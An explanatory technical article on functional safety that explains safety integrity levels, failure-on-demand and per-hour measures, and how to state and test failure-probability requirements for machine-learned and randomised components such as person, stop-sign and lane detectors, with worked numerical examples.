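# Stating and meeting a required failure probability for probabilistic components in safety-related systems

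## Background: safety functions, integrity levels and probabilistic components

Functional safety is the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. For example, a sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before the windings overheat provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation on the windings protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to inputs. Both examples come from the International Electrotechnical Commission's basic guide (IEC, 2004) to IEC 61508, its general standard for safety systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable technology. Process plants and machinery have their own standards derived from IEC 61508.

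Engineers developed these standards for relays, switches and conventional software, whose correct behaviour a designer can specify in advance. Safety-related systems now also contain components built by machine learning, which derives a program's behaviour from examples. One such component is a camera system that detects people near a robot. These components are usually right, but they are sometimes wrong even when nothing in them has broken. Anyone relying on one has to state how often it may be wrong and under what conditions, and then show that it stays within that limit. Most of the vocabulary for doing so comes from functional safety.

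### From hazard to requirement: a guard on a blade

IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, a switch cuts the motor's power and applies a brake. The moving blade is the *hazard*, a potential source of harm. Stopping the blade when the cover opens is the *safety function*, an action a system must take to prevent or limit a specific hazard. Each time the operator lifts the cover while the blade is turning is a *demand*, an occasion when the operator needs the safety function. The *safe state* is a blade at rest.

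A hazard analysis determines what the function has to do. For this machine, it might show that the cover must not open more than 5 mm without the brake acting, and that the blade must stop within one second. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function has to be. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. If the guard fails, the operator could lose a hand or just get a bruise, and the operator might lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. The guard must be more dependable when the possible injury is worse or the exposure is more frequent.

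No guard brings the risk to zero, so the designer aims to reduce it to a *tolerable risk*. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a reprint of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, defines this as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art. Safety functions come after design changes in the order of preference in ISO 12100, the standard on machine risk assessment. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Machine Safety* that the designer first tries to design the hazard out, then adds protective devices such as interlocks and light curtains, and leaves warnings, training and protective clothing for the risk that remains.

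The finished requirement for the blade specifies a safety function and how dependable that function must be. When the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. IEC's example gives the required dependability as "SIL2", a safety integrity level. Both parts of the requirement apply to the whole chain of switch, circuit, contactors, motor and brake, so a perfect switch wired to a worn brake does not meet it.

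### Random and systematic failures

*Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) defines a failure as the loss of the ability to perform as required, a definition it takes from the international electrotechnical vocabulary. The guard can fail by not stopping the blade, by stopping it too late, or by stopping it when nobody has touched the cover. The needless stop interrupts production but injures no one. The other two are *safety-related failures*, which are wrong or missing outputs that can contribute to a hazard. IEC 61508 uses the narrower term "dangerous failure" for failures that count against a safety function. Whether a failure is safety-related depends on the application. A needless stop is harmless on a blade, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway for a pedestrian who is not there creates a hazard.

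Failures also differ in their cause. A *random failure* occurs at an unpredictable time, typically because hardware wears out or breaks. For example, the contacts of the cover switch weld together after some thousands of operations, or a brake spring snaps. A *systematic failure* follows deterministically from a fault in specification, design or training, and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. If the designer positioned the switch to trip at 15 mm instead of 5 mm, every machine of that model has the fault from its first day, and every operator who lifts the cover by 10 mm is exposed to a turning blade. Fixing the fault requires a design change, because a new switch of the same kind would also trip at 15 mm.

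Standards have traditionally quantified random failures because their rates could be measured. A manufacturer who sells a hundred thousand identical switches can count how many fail per million hours of use, and an engineer can combine the failure rates of the switch, relay and brake into a rate for the whole chain. Duplicating a component also reduces the risk of failure, since two switches seldom fail at about the same time unless they share a cause.

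None of that works well for a design fault, which has no wear-out rate and causes a failure every time its trigger occurs. A developer who knew the trigger would remove the fault instead of counting it. Two copies of the same faulty program also fail together. So committees turned to the development process: reviews, specification rules, coding practices, independent checks and tests. Lundteigen (2026) recounts this history in *Functional Safety*. Until the 1980s, electromechanical relays carried out the safety logic. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety engineers objected that software was harder to verify than relay wiring and too easy to alter, and that its faults could lie hidden until particular operating conditions triggered them. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, set out the industry's agreed way of using the new technology despite these objections.

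The position has changed little since. The draft third edition of the standard's first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), still states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It then permits a developer who has met all the requirements to treat the numerical target for the safety function as achieved. Calculation supports that claim for the hardware, but everything else relies on experience and judgement about which development practices work. Much of the case for learned components depends on whether a probability can describe systematic failures.

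### Two ways to count failures

IEC 61508 has two measures for the failure of a safety function, and the choice between them depends on how often demands arise.

The *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the average chance that a safety function fails when someone needs it. It suits functions that stand idle for months. Take a valve that must shut off a pipeline when the pressure rises too high. If the valve seizes in the open position, nobody notices until the next test or the next pressure surge. Let λ be the rate at which the valve seizes, per hour, and τ the number of hours between tests. At a time *t* after a successful test, the chance that the valve has already seized is about λ*t*. Averaged over the whole interval, that gives

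PFD ≈ λτ / 2.

If λ is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour (one seizure in about 228 years) and the test is done once a year (τ = 8,760 hours), the PFD is about 2.2 × 10⁻³, and testing twice a year halves it.

Despite its name, the *probability of dangerous failure per hour* (PFH) is the average hourly frequency of dangerous failures. It suits functions in frequent or continuous use. If operators lift the blade's cover several times a shift, a welded switch meets a demand within hours, long before any yearly test. The risk then depends on how often the guard fails, because almost every failure soon exposes somebody to the blade.

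The usual dividing line between low-demand and high-demand operation is one demand a year. For example, the low-demand table from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, covers up to one demand a year, and its high-demand table covers anything above that.

### Safety integrity levels

A *safety integrity level* (SIL) is one of four levels in IEC 61508, from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4, the most demanding. Each level has a range of target failure measures and a set of development requirements. The ranges below appear in a reference chart from PR electronics, another instrument maker. The last column restates the PFD range as the factor by which the function reduces accident frequency.

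| Level | PFD (low demand) | PFH, per hour (high or continuous demand) | Risk reduction factor (low demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | over 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | over 10, up to 100 |

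The two middle columns agree at the dividing line of one demand a year. At that rate, a function with a PFD of 10⁻³ allows an average of one accident in a thousand years. A year has 8,760 hours, roughly 10⁴, so this is about 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour.

To get from a tolerable risk to a level, an engineer needs two rates. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula for low demand:

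PFD = *h* / *d*,

where *d* is the rate of demands and *h* the highest tolerable rate of the hazardous event. Suppose the pressure in the pipeline rises too high once every two years, so *d* = 0.5 per year, and the operator can tolerate a rupture once in a thousand years, so *h* = 0.001 per year. The required PFD is 0.001 / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻³. The risk reduction factor is the inverse, *d*/*h* = 500 (Omron attaches the name to *h*/*d*, against common usage). Either figure leads to SIL 2.

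An integrity level is less precise than a PFD because it covers a range of values. With a yearly test, the valve had a PFD of 2.2 × 10⁻³, which is well within the SIL 2 range but exceeds the target of 2 × 10⁻³ even without the pressure sensor and the controller. An engineer who carried forward only the label "SIL 2" would not notice that the system misses its target.

The blade guard faces many demands a day, so nearly every dangerous failure of the guard leads to an exposure. The limit on its PFH is therefore the tolerable rate of exposures. A rate of once in 1,000 years of continuous running is 1 / (1,000 × 8,760), or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is again in SIL 2 but close to the boundary with SIL 3.

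The table leaves out functions that need less than SIL 1 because they fall outside the standard. At the strict end, it stops at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 2025 IEC draft sets these as the lowest targets for a single safety-related system, on the ground that relatively complex systems cannot at present do better. SIL 4 is rare, but according to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements*, railway signalling often requires it for critical functions.

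A component can meet the numerical range for a SIL in this table and still fall short of that level. Lundteigen and Rausand tie the ranges to random hardware failures, but a SIL also has other requirements. Lundteigen lists enough spare hardware to survive a fault, measures to avoid and correct systematic faults, the collection of failure data in service to check the original estimate, documentation, and competent staff.

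Other industries set these requirements differently. Civil aviation assigns each aircraft function or item a *development assurance level* (DAL), from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those whose failure has no effect on safety. The DAL sets only how rigorous development must be. A separate *quantitative safety objective* limits the average probability of the failure, for example to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure of a large aeroplane.

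ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, defines four automotive safety integrity levels, ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest. Engineers choose among them by rating how severe an injury could be, how often the driving situation occurs and how well the driver could still control the vehicle. As with a SIL, each level has development requirements, and the upper levels also have numerical targets for random hardware failures.

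### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

Engineers call a component probabilistic in three different situations, and the word hides how little they have in common.

*A deterministic model can have a statistical error rate.* Consider a neural network that examines camera images for people near the blade. Its parameters are fixed after training, so the same image always produces the same output, apart from small rounding differences between processors. The randomness comes from which images the network receives. Suppose it misses 0.05% of the people in daylight images and 0.4% in night images, and that one image in five comes from the night shift. Its overall miss rate is 0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 0.4% = 0.12%. If the factory moves to equal day and night shifts, the rate rises to 0.225% without any change to the network. The miss rate therefore depends on both the network and its *operating domain*,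 the conditions in which people intend to use it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives a medical example in which an imaging system trained on data from a university hospital has a higher error rate at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

Each of these misses is a systematic failure by the definitions above, because it results from the training, recurs with the same image, and can be removed only by changing the model or its surroundings. Expressing the error rate as a percentage makes these misses look like random failures.

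Some components output a probability, a set or a distribution. A network that detects people, for example, might give "person, 0.97" instead of yes or no. The National Academies also describe an object detector that gives a probability distribution over an object's possible locations, and a predictor that gives a set of places to which a pedestrian may be heading. A single output of this kind is hard to call right or wrong, because when the network gives 0.97, there should be no person in 3 cases out of 100. Engineers can instead check *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the predictor's sets should contain the pedestrian's true destination with probability 0.99, they must contain it 99% of the time.

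Calibration alone does not make a detector useful. If one image in twenty contains a person, a component that outputs 0.05 for every image is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish images with a person from images without one. Someone must also choose a rule for turning an output such as 0.97 or 0.30 into a decision about whether to brake, and the safety-related failure occurs when that decision is wrong.

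Some components draw random numbers while running. One example is the rapidly-exploring random tree, which many robots use to plan their movements. The planner picks positions at random and links those it can reach without a collision, until the links form a path to the goal. Two runs from the same starting point can yield different paths, and one run may reach its time limit without finding a path while the next succeeds. Repetition helps because the randomness is inside the component. If each independent attempt fails with probability 0.1, the probability that three in a row fail is 0.001. Repetition does not help the person detector, which gives the same miss every time it runs on the same image. An engineer can also make the planner as repeatable as the detector by fixing the seed, the starting value from which the computer generates its random numbers.

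One product can contain several kinds of probabilistic component. A delivery robot might use a network with fixed parameters to produce a distribution over a pedestrian's next steps, and a randomised planner to find a path around the pedestrian. A single failure probability for the robot has to cover errors from each source, and a test that detects errors from one source may miss errors from another.

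### The requirement that no detector can meet

Suppose now that the blade has no cover, because workers must feed material to it by hand, and that a camera and a neural network replace the switch. In the old form, the requirement would be: "The component shall detect every person who comes within two metres of the blade, and the machine shall stop within one second."

The part of the switch's requirement that describes its function could be absolute, because a sound switch trips at 5 mm every time. The only allowance it needs is for breakage, which the SIL supplies. The camera system, however, misses people even when every part of it is working. The National Academies give several causes. Distance, poor light, fog or smoke can leave the image ambiguous. The training data can have gaps or wrong labels supplied by human annotators, and learning methods tend to make more mistakes on uncommon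 cases. Better data and sensors reduce the misses, but the National Academies conclude that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect" and that designers must plan for this.

The developer also cannot rely on proof. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (Institution of Engineering and Technology, 2024) explains that safety arguments traditionally rest on showing that a system operates deterministically and that its operation is safe across all its functions. The person detector is deterministic, but this helps little because nobody can list all the images it will receive. Its training examples are in effect its specification, and no set of examples covers every posture, garment and shadow.

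Standards committees have begun to provide for such components. The Bureau of Indian Standards text sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no sufficient methods are known. Deep learning models more likely belong in Class II or III. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 allows Class II software if the developer also meets a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, the draft allows a SIL only for the hardware that runs the software. The 2010 edition remains in force. According to IEC (2026), voting on the new first part closed on 13 November 2026. *Standards Development*, from the British industry group The 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

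Even when a standard permits a probabilistic component, someone still has to write the component's requirement. No component can satisfy "the component shall detect every person". One missed person in a million test images would put a detector in breach, and an assessor would have to either reject every detector on the market or ignore the requirement. Softer wording, such as "shall detect people reliably", gives a tester nothing to measure. The requirement therefore needs wording that a component can satisfy and a tester can check.

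## Defining a failure probability and writing it as a requirement

The obvious replacement for "shall detect every person" is a maximum probability of missing one. An old objection is that the detector's misses are systematic failures, which recur whenever the same image does, so it is not clear what a probability of failure would describe. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) raise the same objection about software in general. They write that some mechanical engineers want a reliability figure for every component, and that for software this figure is either 1 or 0.

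### A probability that comes from the inputs

The objection depends on treating determinism and predictability as the same property. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) distinguish them in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*. The detector is deterministic, but its next failure is unpredictable because nobody knows which images the camera will take tomorrow.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, turns this into a definition. Let Pr(*x*) be the probability that input *x* occurs in use. Let *w*(*x*) equal 1 if the model's output for *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

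P(failure) = Σ *w*(*x*) · Pr(*x*),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. In other words, take the inputs that the model gets wrong and add up how often they occur. The result is the share of wrong outputs in an endless run of inputs drawn with those probabilities. If the inputs vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. The idea is not special to machine learning. Ladkin (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, built the same 0-or-1 function for ordinary programs and pointed out that its value is random whenever the input is.

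Suppose two factories use the same detector, and the camera at the blade can produce only five different images, all with a person within two metres.

| Image | Detector's output | *w*(*x*) | Pr(*x*), factory A | Pr(*x*), factory B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, by day | person | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Crouching, by day | person | 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Standing, at night | person | 0 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
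| Crouching, at night | no person | 1 | 0.015 | 0.09 |
| Half hidden by sheet metal | no person | 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The failure probability is 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.02 at factory A and 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 at factory B, five times as high, although the same detector makes the same two mistakes at both. Quoting a failure probability for the component alone is therefore meaningless.

Machine-learning developers already work with this sum as a model's *generalisation error*, which is its average loss over the distribution of inputs it will receive in use. Pai proves that for a yes/no classifier, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the generalisation error equals the failure probability. Nobody can list every image a real camera might take, so developers estimate the sum from a sample.

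Pai's general definition counts every wrong output. For a safety requirement, *w*(*x*) should be 1 only for a safety-related failure, so it is 0 when the blade stops needlessly.

### Components that draw random numbers

A randomised planner can succeed and fail on the same input, so a 0 or a 1 no longer describes it. The definition extends easily. Replace *w*(*x*) with *r*(*x*), the probability that the component fails on input *x*, taken over its own random draws:

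P(failure) = Σ *r*(*x*) · Pr(*x*).

A fixed model is the special case in which every *r*(*x*) is 0 or 1.

A robot might work in three kinds of surroundings. On open floors, which make up 95% of cases, its planner fails to find a path in time with probability 0.001. In narrow aisles, which make up 4.9%, it fails with probability 0.1. In the remaining 0.1%, the layout is so cramped that the planner always runs out of time. The overall failure probability of one attempt is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.049 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.00685.

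If the robot tries three times with fresh random numbers, the attempts still share the same surroundings, so the engineer has to cube each *r*(*x*) before averaging. Open floors then contribute almost nothing, narrow aisles contribute 0.000049, and the cramped layouts still contribute 0.001, for a total failure probability of about 0.00105. Cubing the average, 0.00685, would instead give about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is too low by a factor of more than three thousand. Retrying removes the failures that come from the random draws, but not those that come from the layout.

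### The dispute over using the figure

The arithmetic is uncontroversial, but people disagree about whether such a figure belongs in a safety case, and this dispute is much older than neural networks. According to the book chapter *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, software engineers have been developing the statistical treatment of program failures for over forty years and have used it successfully on protection systems in British nuclear power plants.

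Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) argue for it in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, starting from the whole safety function. Engineers currently compare only random hardware faults with the function's target failure measure, although systematic faults also cause failures. Even if developers avoid faults, remove them and design the system to tolerate them, some will remain when the product ships. Kläs and colleagues propose to forecast how often those remaining faults will become active and count the result against the target. They think this suits learned components especially well, because such components very probably contain residual faults and good techniques exist for estimating how often they matter.

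Besides meeting the required failure probability, developers have to show that they removed faults as far as was reasonably practicable. Otherwise a lenient target could excuse a lack of effort. For example, a warning device for a small risk that nobody had previously addressed might be worth having even if it often failed to warn, so its developer could meet the target without trying very hard.

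Braband and Schäbe (2020), of the railway supplier Siemens Mobility and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, take a similar position in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*. They interpret IEC 61508 as requiring predictable systems, which for conventional equipment means making systematic failures negligible and random ones sufficiently rare. A learned classifier cannot meet the requirement in that form, because it infers the boundary between classes from a sample and will misclassify some objects. Braband and Schäbe would instead accept "statistically predictable" behaviour and count the model's errors against the budget for dangerous random failures.

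One example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. If the measurements in each group follow a normal distribution, the group averages are six standard deviations apart, and the boundary is midway between them, the system misclassifies an object from either group with probability 0.00135. This figure is exact only because the example assumes the true distributions are known. A real system has to learn them from data, so the error probability is also uncertain.

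A fixed model's errors are random because its inputs vary. Braband and Schäbe attribute the errors to random behaviour of the software, but in their own example the sorting rule never changes and only the objects vary randomly. The difference matters in design because a second copy of the same network repeats every mistake of the first. Designers can still count model errors against the random-failure budget, as long as they don't treat them as independent failures.

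The ISO/IEC technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints takes a similar but more cautious position. It accepts that many trained systems are deterministic in use, but says that people typically describe their performance statistically when the inputs are numerous and continuous. Statistical evaluation can't give a hard upper bound on the error rate, but for a given input distribution it can give a confidence bound on the maximum error. This relies on the key assumption that the test data resemble the production data closely enough.

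Pai explains that civil aviation guidance for airborne software and programmable hardware deliberately avoids failure probabilities and relies on rigorous development to find and correct errors. Engineers give numerical safety objectives only to hardware. Daniels and Tudor quote the software guidance, DO-178C, as saying that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate, and that available prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

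That second remark applies only to methods that predict reliability from development metrics, such as the structure of the code or the rate at which reviewers find defects. It does not apply to counting failures on representative inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (2014) describe the gap between assurance, which mostly consists of examining requirements, specifications and code for faults, and a claim about failure probability, which concerns repeated executions.

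Daniels and Tudor also criticize the counting itself, much of which treats each use of a program as a *Bernoulli trial*, an event with two outcomes whose probabilities stay the same from one trial to the next. They describe programs for which this is false. One has a counter that wraps around to zero after 65,535 and then causes a wrong output, so 65,535 successes in a row are followed by a certain failure. Another mishandles 29 February, so if it were started on 1 March 2016, it would run correctly for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. They also cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a small change from the operating profile of Ariane 4 had catastrophic effects on the software.

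Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples break the conditions for using the model. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-day case a textbook sampling mistake, because if a program's behaviour depends on the date, the tests have to sample the dates on which people will use it. They consider the model reasonable for a reactor protection system, where demands may be a year apart and the result of one is unlikely to affect the next. The software-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B reactor was allowed at most one failure per thousand demands, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that it met this limit. Littlewood and Strigini agree with Daniels and Tudor that no one can demonstrate a figure such as 10⁻⁹ before a system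 enters service.

The reply is more convincing against some of the examples than others. The counter needs memory, which Pai notes a feedforward network lacks because each output depends only on the current input. (A tracker that combines successive outputs does have memory.) The leap day and the rocket are harder to dismiss. Tests should sample the real conditions of use, but for a camera in the open world it is hard to know whether they have done so.

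Opinion remains divided on whether failure probabilities can be assigned to software and learned models. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) called statistical evaluation of safety-related software "controversial at time of writing", even though the methods in IEC 61508 cannot handle a component whose inner workings cannot readily be analysed. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) reported that the joint American and European committee drafting aviation guidance on machine learning had split over whether a model has a failure rate, as engineers had over conventional software. A draft from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency accepted failure rates for learned models, which Pai thought contradicted the agency's position on software. By 2025 Pai expected regulators to require numerical objectives for learned components alongside development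 assurance levels.

Aviation's caution is partly justified, because no development level converts into a failure rate and a measured rate no longer applies when the inputs change. But leaving out the number makes sense only if developers can specify correct behaviour and then build it. A person detector has no complete specification, and its developer knows before delivery that it will miss some people. For such components, it is better to state the failure probability along with the inputs for which it holds, set it within the range that tests can verify, and keep the requirements on development.

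### The parts of a requirement

Kläs and colleagues give an example that shows how much such a requirement has to contain. A car must stop at junctions with stop signs, and a camera component decides from an image whether there is a sign. The component shall miss a sign without giving a warning with a probability below 0.002, and the confidence level is 0.9999. (Both numbers are illustrative.) Written out in full, with the conditions that they attach elsewhere in the example, the requirement becomes:

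*On public roads in Germany, for an image that contains a stop sign, the probability that the component outputs "no stop sign" without a warning shall be below 0.002 per image, demonstrated at a confidence level of 0.9999.*

| Part | In this requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure event | The output is "no stop sign" | Testers count harmless errors together with dangerous ones |
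| Condition | The image contains a stop sign | Images of empty road dilute the misses |
| Unit of exposure | One image | Readers take 0.002 to be per junction or per hour |
| Operating domain | Public roads in Germany | The developer tests in easier surroundings |
| Bound | Below 0.002 | There is no pass mark |
| Confidence level | 0.9999 | A handful of lucky test images is enough to pass |
| Treatment of warnings | A miss with a warning does not count | The developer gets no credit for detecting doubtful outputs |

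**Failure event.** Defining a failure requires deciding what the correct output was, which is harder for pedestrians than for stop signs. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), describes "pedestrian" as a concept that nobody can fully specify. It cites an experiment in which people sorted the same web pages into categories twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. A requirement for a pedestrian detector should therefore state whether "pedestrian" includes a cyclist pushing a bicycle, or a child behind a parked car with only their head visible.

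The event may also extend over several images. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) considers a self-driving car that must identify pedestrians from 50 metres away. It requires that the detector not miss any pedestrian in more than one of five frames, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. This requirement is stricter than a 20% miss rate per frame, which it is easily mistaken for. If misses were independent and occurred at that rate, 26% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more. As worded, the requirement is also absolute, so a single bad sequence breaches it. A version that a detector could satisfy would define the event as "missed in more than one of five frames" and bound its probability.

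Excluding misses that come with a warning makes sense only if the warning leads to a safe *fallback*. Kläs and colleagues mention slowing down, asking the driver to take over, and switching to a simpler channel with proven safety. A component that attached a warning to every image would have no unwarned misses but would be useless, so a second requirement must limit how often warnings may occur, for instance to one image in a hundred.

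The confidence level of 0.9999 describes the test procedure. If 10,000 teams each tested a component on a fresh random sample and calculated an upper limit on its miss probability in the same way, at most about one should get a limit below the true value. Raising the confidence level makes the test harder to pass but doesn't change the component. With 100,000 images of stop signs, a miss probability of 0.002 corresponds to 200 expected misses, but the developer in this example must observe fewer than 149 to pass. Multiplying 0.9999 by 0.998 does not give the probability that the component works.

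### Why 99.8% accuracy is a different requirement

A component can have an accuracy above 99.8% without having a failure probability below 0.002, because *accuracy* is the share of all outputs that are correct, whether or not the image contains a sign. Suppose that one road image in a thousand shows a stop sign. A component that always outputs "no stop sign" is then right 99.9% of the time, so it meets the accuracy requirement even though it misses every stop sign.

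A component can also fail the accuracy requirement while meeting the required miss probability. For example, a component that misses one sign in a thousand and reports a sign in 1% of the images without one has an accuracy of about 99%, which is too low, but its miss probability is half the permitted 0.002. The false alarms may well be a nuisance or even a hazard, since following traffic does not expect a car to stop on an open road. If so, they should have their own bound, because a bound on the combined errors does not control either type separately.

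*Recall*, the share of actual signs that the component detects, comes closer to a failure-probability requirement. A recall above 99.8% is the same as a miss rate below 0.002. A recall figure still does not specify an operating domain or confidence level, and it does not account for warnings. Shahbeigi and Hawkins add in their survey that recall, whether high or low, does not translate directly into safe or unsafe operation, because the consequences depend on the situation. For example, a missed speed-limit sign matters less on an empty road than on a busy one.

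### Converting between demands and hours

A component requirement often uses one unit of exposure and the hazard analysis another. If each demand leads to one decision, the conversion is a multiplication:

failures per hour = demands per hour × failure probability per demand.

Suppose a car passes three stop signs in an hour of driving and the component makes one decision per sign. With a failure probability of 0.002, the component would miss 3 × 0.002 = 0.006 signs per hour without warning, or one in about 167 hours. Someone who drives an hour a day would experience such a miss roughly every five and a half months. By comparison, the weakest SIL 1 function in continuous use may fail dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours. To reach 10⁻⁷ per hour on its own, the component would have to miss at most one sign in 30 million. Kläs and colleagues therefore expect other measures, such as combining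 several sources of information, to stop most misses from becoming hazards.

The calculation assumed one decision per sign, but a real camera might take twenty images as the car approaches. The figure of 0.002 per image doesn't by itself determine the probability of missing the sign altogether. That probability would be practically zero if the misses were independent, but 0.002 again if all twenty images failed or succeeded together, perhaps because a branch covers half the sign. Successive images look alike, so independence is a poor assumption, and Pai warns against relying on it when verifying a component. The safest remedy is to write the requirement per approach to a sign and test it on whole approaches.

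The number of images matters more for a failure that can happen at any moment. The camera in the pedestrian example by Gauerhof and colleagues takes 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour. At that rate, one false alarm per million images means about one every nine hours.

*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, another book chapter, distinguishes two quantities that are both called "probability of failure on demand". The one in IEC 61508 is the average over time that applied to the pipeline valve, and more frequent testing lowers it. The other is a constant chance of failure at each demand, which testing a fixed network more often does not change.

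### From the vehicle to the model

An engineer who knows the parts of a requirement still needs a way to choose the numbers in it. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found little work that links requirements for a whole system to requirements for its learned components. In a later paper, *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025), Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues try to make that link for a car that keeps itself centred in its lane on an American highway.

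They begin with a requirement in a conventional format: when lane markings are visible, the lane detector shall output their positions to the lane tracker. This has the same defect as "shall detect every person". They replace it with a template with slots for the context, a condition, a metric, its acceptable value, the number of inputs over which to judge it, the probability of failure and the confidence. The slot for the number of inputs is useful for video, where one bad frame is often harmless but a long run of them is not.

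The vehicle must stay within its safe area with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The perception requirement derived from this is that the error in the car's sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The model must have an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision (the share of reported markings that are real) above 0.995. The model may be wrong in one frame out of nine even though the system must fail less than once in a hundred million hours, because only a long unbroken run of errors moves the car out of its lane.

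The weakest step is the one from 143 frames to a single frame. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors tend to persist and use a growth factor of 1.05 to reach a limit of 0.027 on the failure probability per frame. That limit follows if all 143 frames must fail and each is 5% more likely to fail than the one before. But on this model the failure probability of a single frame exceeds 1 after about 75 frames, so this is not an ordinary probability calculation. The limit would imply an accuracy of at least 0.973. They relax this to 0.889, citing other protective measures in the system and offline test results, but give no calculation that connects the two values.

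They also make a smaller mistake with units, limiting the *mean squared error* of the detected lane positions to 0.66 metres to match the permitted sideways error. Mean squared error is measured in square metres here, and a value of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is over the limit. Because the requirement applies to an average, it also permits a few much larger errors if the rest are small. Limiting the probability that the error exceeds 0.66 metres would have stated the intended requirement directly.

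The case study still improves on a bare accuracy target because it gives a reason for every number, so readers can find the doubtful steps. Its template is worth adopting even for engineers who would derive the values differently.

### Averages and subgroups

A requirement can contain every part listed above and still permit a dangerous component. Suppose that one stop sign in a thousand is behind a branch that makes the component miss it every time, and that the component never misses any other sign. If drivers pass all signs equally often, the average failure probability is 0.001, well below 0.002. But it is 1 at the junctions with the branches, and people who live nearby face that risk every day, however well the component performs elsewhere. The toy detector at the blade has the same flaw. It fails in 2% of cases at factory A, but it fails every time for a worker who crouches at night.

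Written as a formula, the average over subgroups is

P(failure) = Σ *s*(*g*) · *p*(*g*),

where *s*(*g*) is the share of demands that belong to subgroup *g* and *p*(*g*) is the failure probability within it. A small share can conceal a large *p*(*g*). The remedy is to put a bound on each *p*(*g*) separately, for example: "the probability of an unwarned miss shall be below 0.002 by day, below 0.002 at night and below 0.002 in rain at any hour". Subgroups may overlap, as these do, as long as together they cover the whole operating domain.

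Separate bounds also limit the overall figure when the mix of subgroups changes. If the subgroups cover the domain without overlapping and every *p*(*g*) is below 0.002, the overall figure is below 0.002 for any mix. For example, a factory can move half its work to the night shift and still meet its requirement, provided that conditions within each shift do not change. An engineer can also set different bounds where the consequences differ, such as 0.0005 on fast roads and 0.002 in residential streets.

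Shahbeigi and colleagues do this with *partial operational domains*, subsets of the operating domain that each describe a specific set of conditions. They start with one, such as a sunny highway, and add others by varying one attribute at a time, such as rain in place of sun, until the subsets cover every attribute that could affect the model. For a lane detector, that includes road surface but probably not air temperature. They also record the attributes they leave out, so that a reviewer can check that the subsets are complete. Each performance requirement then applies to a named set of these domains.

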